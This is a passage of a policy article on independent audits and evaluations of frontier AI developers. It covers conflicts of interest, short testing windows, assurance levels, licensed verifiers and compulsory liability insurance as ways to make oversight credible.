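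The rules on other financial ties may also miss important cases. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other firms, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and the companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict.

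Illinois forbids a "financial interest" between the developer and auditor but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a separate contract would count. California's wording includes business relationships, so it seems more likely to cover one. But the auditor normally decides for itself whether a relationship would impair its judgement, at least until someone complains.

### What evaluators say about their position

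An evaluator might fear losing access to a company's models as well as losing payment. METR says that it controls its own research methods and takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their models. But it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Without early access, a group like METR can't do much of its most important work.

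A developer can also limit an evaluation by allowing little time for it. SecureBio, the nonprofit that studies biological risks, agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra before its release but got four, so it narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

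The Illinois law only partly meets that demand. It requires a yearly compliance audit, but it doesn't require an outside test before each release or set a minimum time for such tests. A developer could give an evaluator four days, truthfully report the evaluator's involvement and pass its audit, provided its own framework didn't promise more time.

SecureBio was at least able to tell the public how little time it had. Evaluators publish such disclosures under AEF-1, and several post their full reports on their own websites. But companies' system cards often give few details about how testers reached their results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, described transparency in the field as "quite poor overall right now".

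Hatheway proposes a network of independent research institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding from government and philanthropy. These institutes could criticise a developer without losing their income. But they would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, unless a law or a major customer required the developer to give them access.

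Auditor independence makes reports more honest but doesn't improve the science behind the tests. Even well-funded evaluators with plenty of time would have trouble predicting how a model behaves outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions about other settings from test results. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents, because more things can affect the result.

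### How much assurance an audit gives

An audited company may want customers to believe more than the auditor established. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. These levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, unlike the access levels proposed for EU evaluations.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular AI system. The paper describes this level as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's claims and examines the organisation as a whole. The paper recommends that the most advanced developers reach this level soon.

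At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, technically or organisationally, so by their account no audit available today can rule out such deception. They call for research and trial audits.

Auditing the whole organisation addresses risks that an evaluator would miss by testing only the product on sale. A company can cause harm with a model it uses only internally, or have a model stolen because of poor security. Illinois's audit also examines internal controls and how the developer manages the risks of internal use.

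Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections for auditors' independence that the state laws lack or include only in part. They want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing in either direction. California has a waiting period only for people moving into auditing. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

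Another proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees auditors of listed US companies. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If it also repeated parts of some audits, it would provide the back-checks that Duflo and colleagues considered essential in Gujarat.

The paper warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. It recommends that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. An annual audit like Illinois's can't do this on its own. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a yearly report could easily describe a model the company has already replaced.

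The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, some of whose employers would probably gain work if more companies needed audits or insurance. That doesn't make their recommendations wrong, and the call for an outside body to discipline auditors would constrain some of their own organisations. (Authorship doesn't imply that each person endorses every claim.)

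### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

California's verification organisations come from a broader idea about how to regulate AI, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a limit on a certain risk, and licenses private organisations to work out how developers should achieve it. Developers have to pay for oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for their business. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw a licence.

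Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, has argued for a related approach that he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters say that lawmakers understand advanced AI less well than its developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. A specialist organisation could change its tests as soon as a new danger appeared, without waiting for a legislature.

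The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five such organisations. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. Virginia has asked a state commission to study using such organisations.

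*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition among those organisations might then make certificates easier to get as well as improve the tests.

Supporters can answer that verifiers who sell easy passes would lose their licences. That threat works only if the government can detect undeserved passes, which Gujarat's board had no reliable way to do before the back-checks. Regular checks on a sample of certified models would make the threat much more credible.

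### Compulsory insurance

The essay's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurer risks its own money when it judges a model's safety. An auditor collects its fee even if it overestimates that safety. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm for which the developer would be liable, an expected cost of $100 million a year. If an insurer trusts inflated test results and puts the chance at 0.2%, it will charge about $20 million plus expenses and lose about $80 million a year on average.

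An insurer would therefore have a reason to pay for independent tests and choose strict evaluators. The developer would ultimately pay for the tests through its premium, but the evaluator would work for the insurer. This would separate the developer from the evaluator somewhat as Gujarat's central pool did, but no public authority would have to assign the work.

The incentive would be weaker in practice than in this example, partly because the harm is rare. At 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance of ten years without a claim. During those years, a lenient insurer would look more successful than a careful one, since it could charge less and win more customers. Developers could shop for lenient insurers, as they might for lenient auditors. A regulator could counter this by requiring insurers to hold enough capital to pay a very large claim, which would raise premiums.

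Insurers also won't offer unlimited cover. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the same mistake costs the insurer about $8 million a year instead of $80 million. The harm above the limit falls on the victims, or on a developer that may not be able to pay. The US nuclear industry deals with a similar problem by combining private insurance with a shared fund that reactor owners pay into after a serious accident. A similar arrangement for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, though a disaster could still exceed the fund.

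Insurers may also be unwilling to take part. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and recommend that governments settle these requests quickly. They also recommend that public buyers require frontier AI companies to have explicit cover for AI-related risks. That would be easier to introduce than a general insurance law, because a company could refuse and lose only its government sales. But if a law required insurance and no insurer offered it, insurers would in effect have banned the product. Some people would welcome that for a model nobody can show to be safe, but it would give private firms a great deal of power over which models reach the market.

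Liability insurance also covers only harm for which the developer is legally responsible. If criminals use several models to plan an attack, the victims may not be able to prove that the attack depended on any one model. The less likely a successful claim is, the less an insurer gains from finding the danger in advance.

An insurer would also need a way to estimate the risk. Car insurers can learn from millions of past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. An insurer would have to rely on the developer's own results or hire one of the few organisations able to test a frontier model, and then persuade the developer to allow more than four days for testing.
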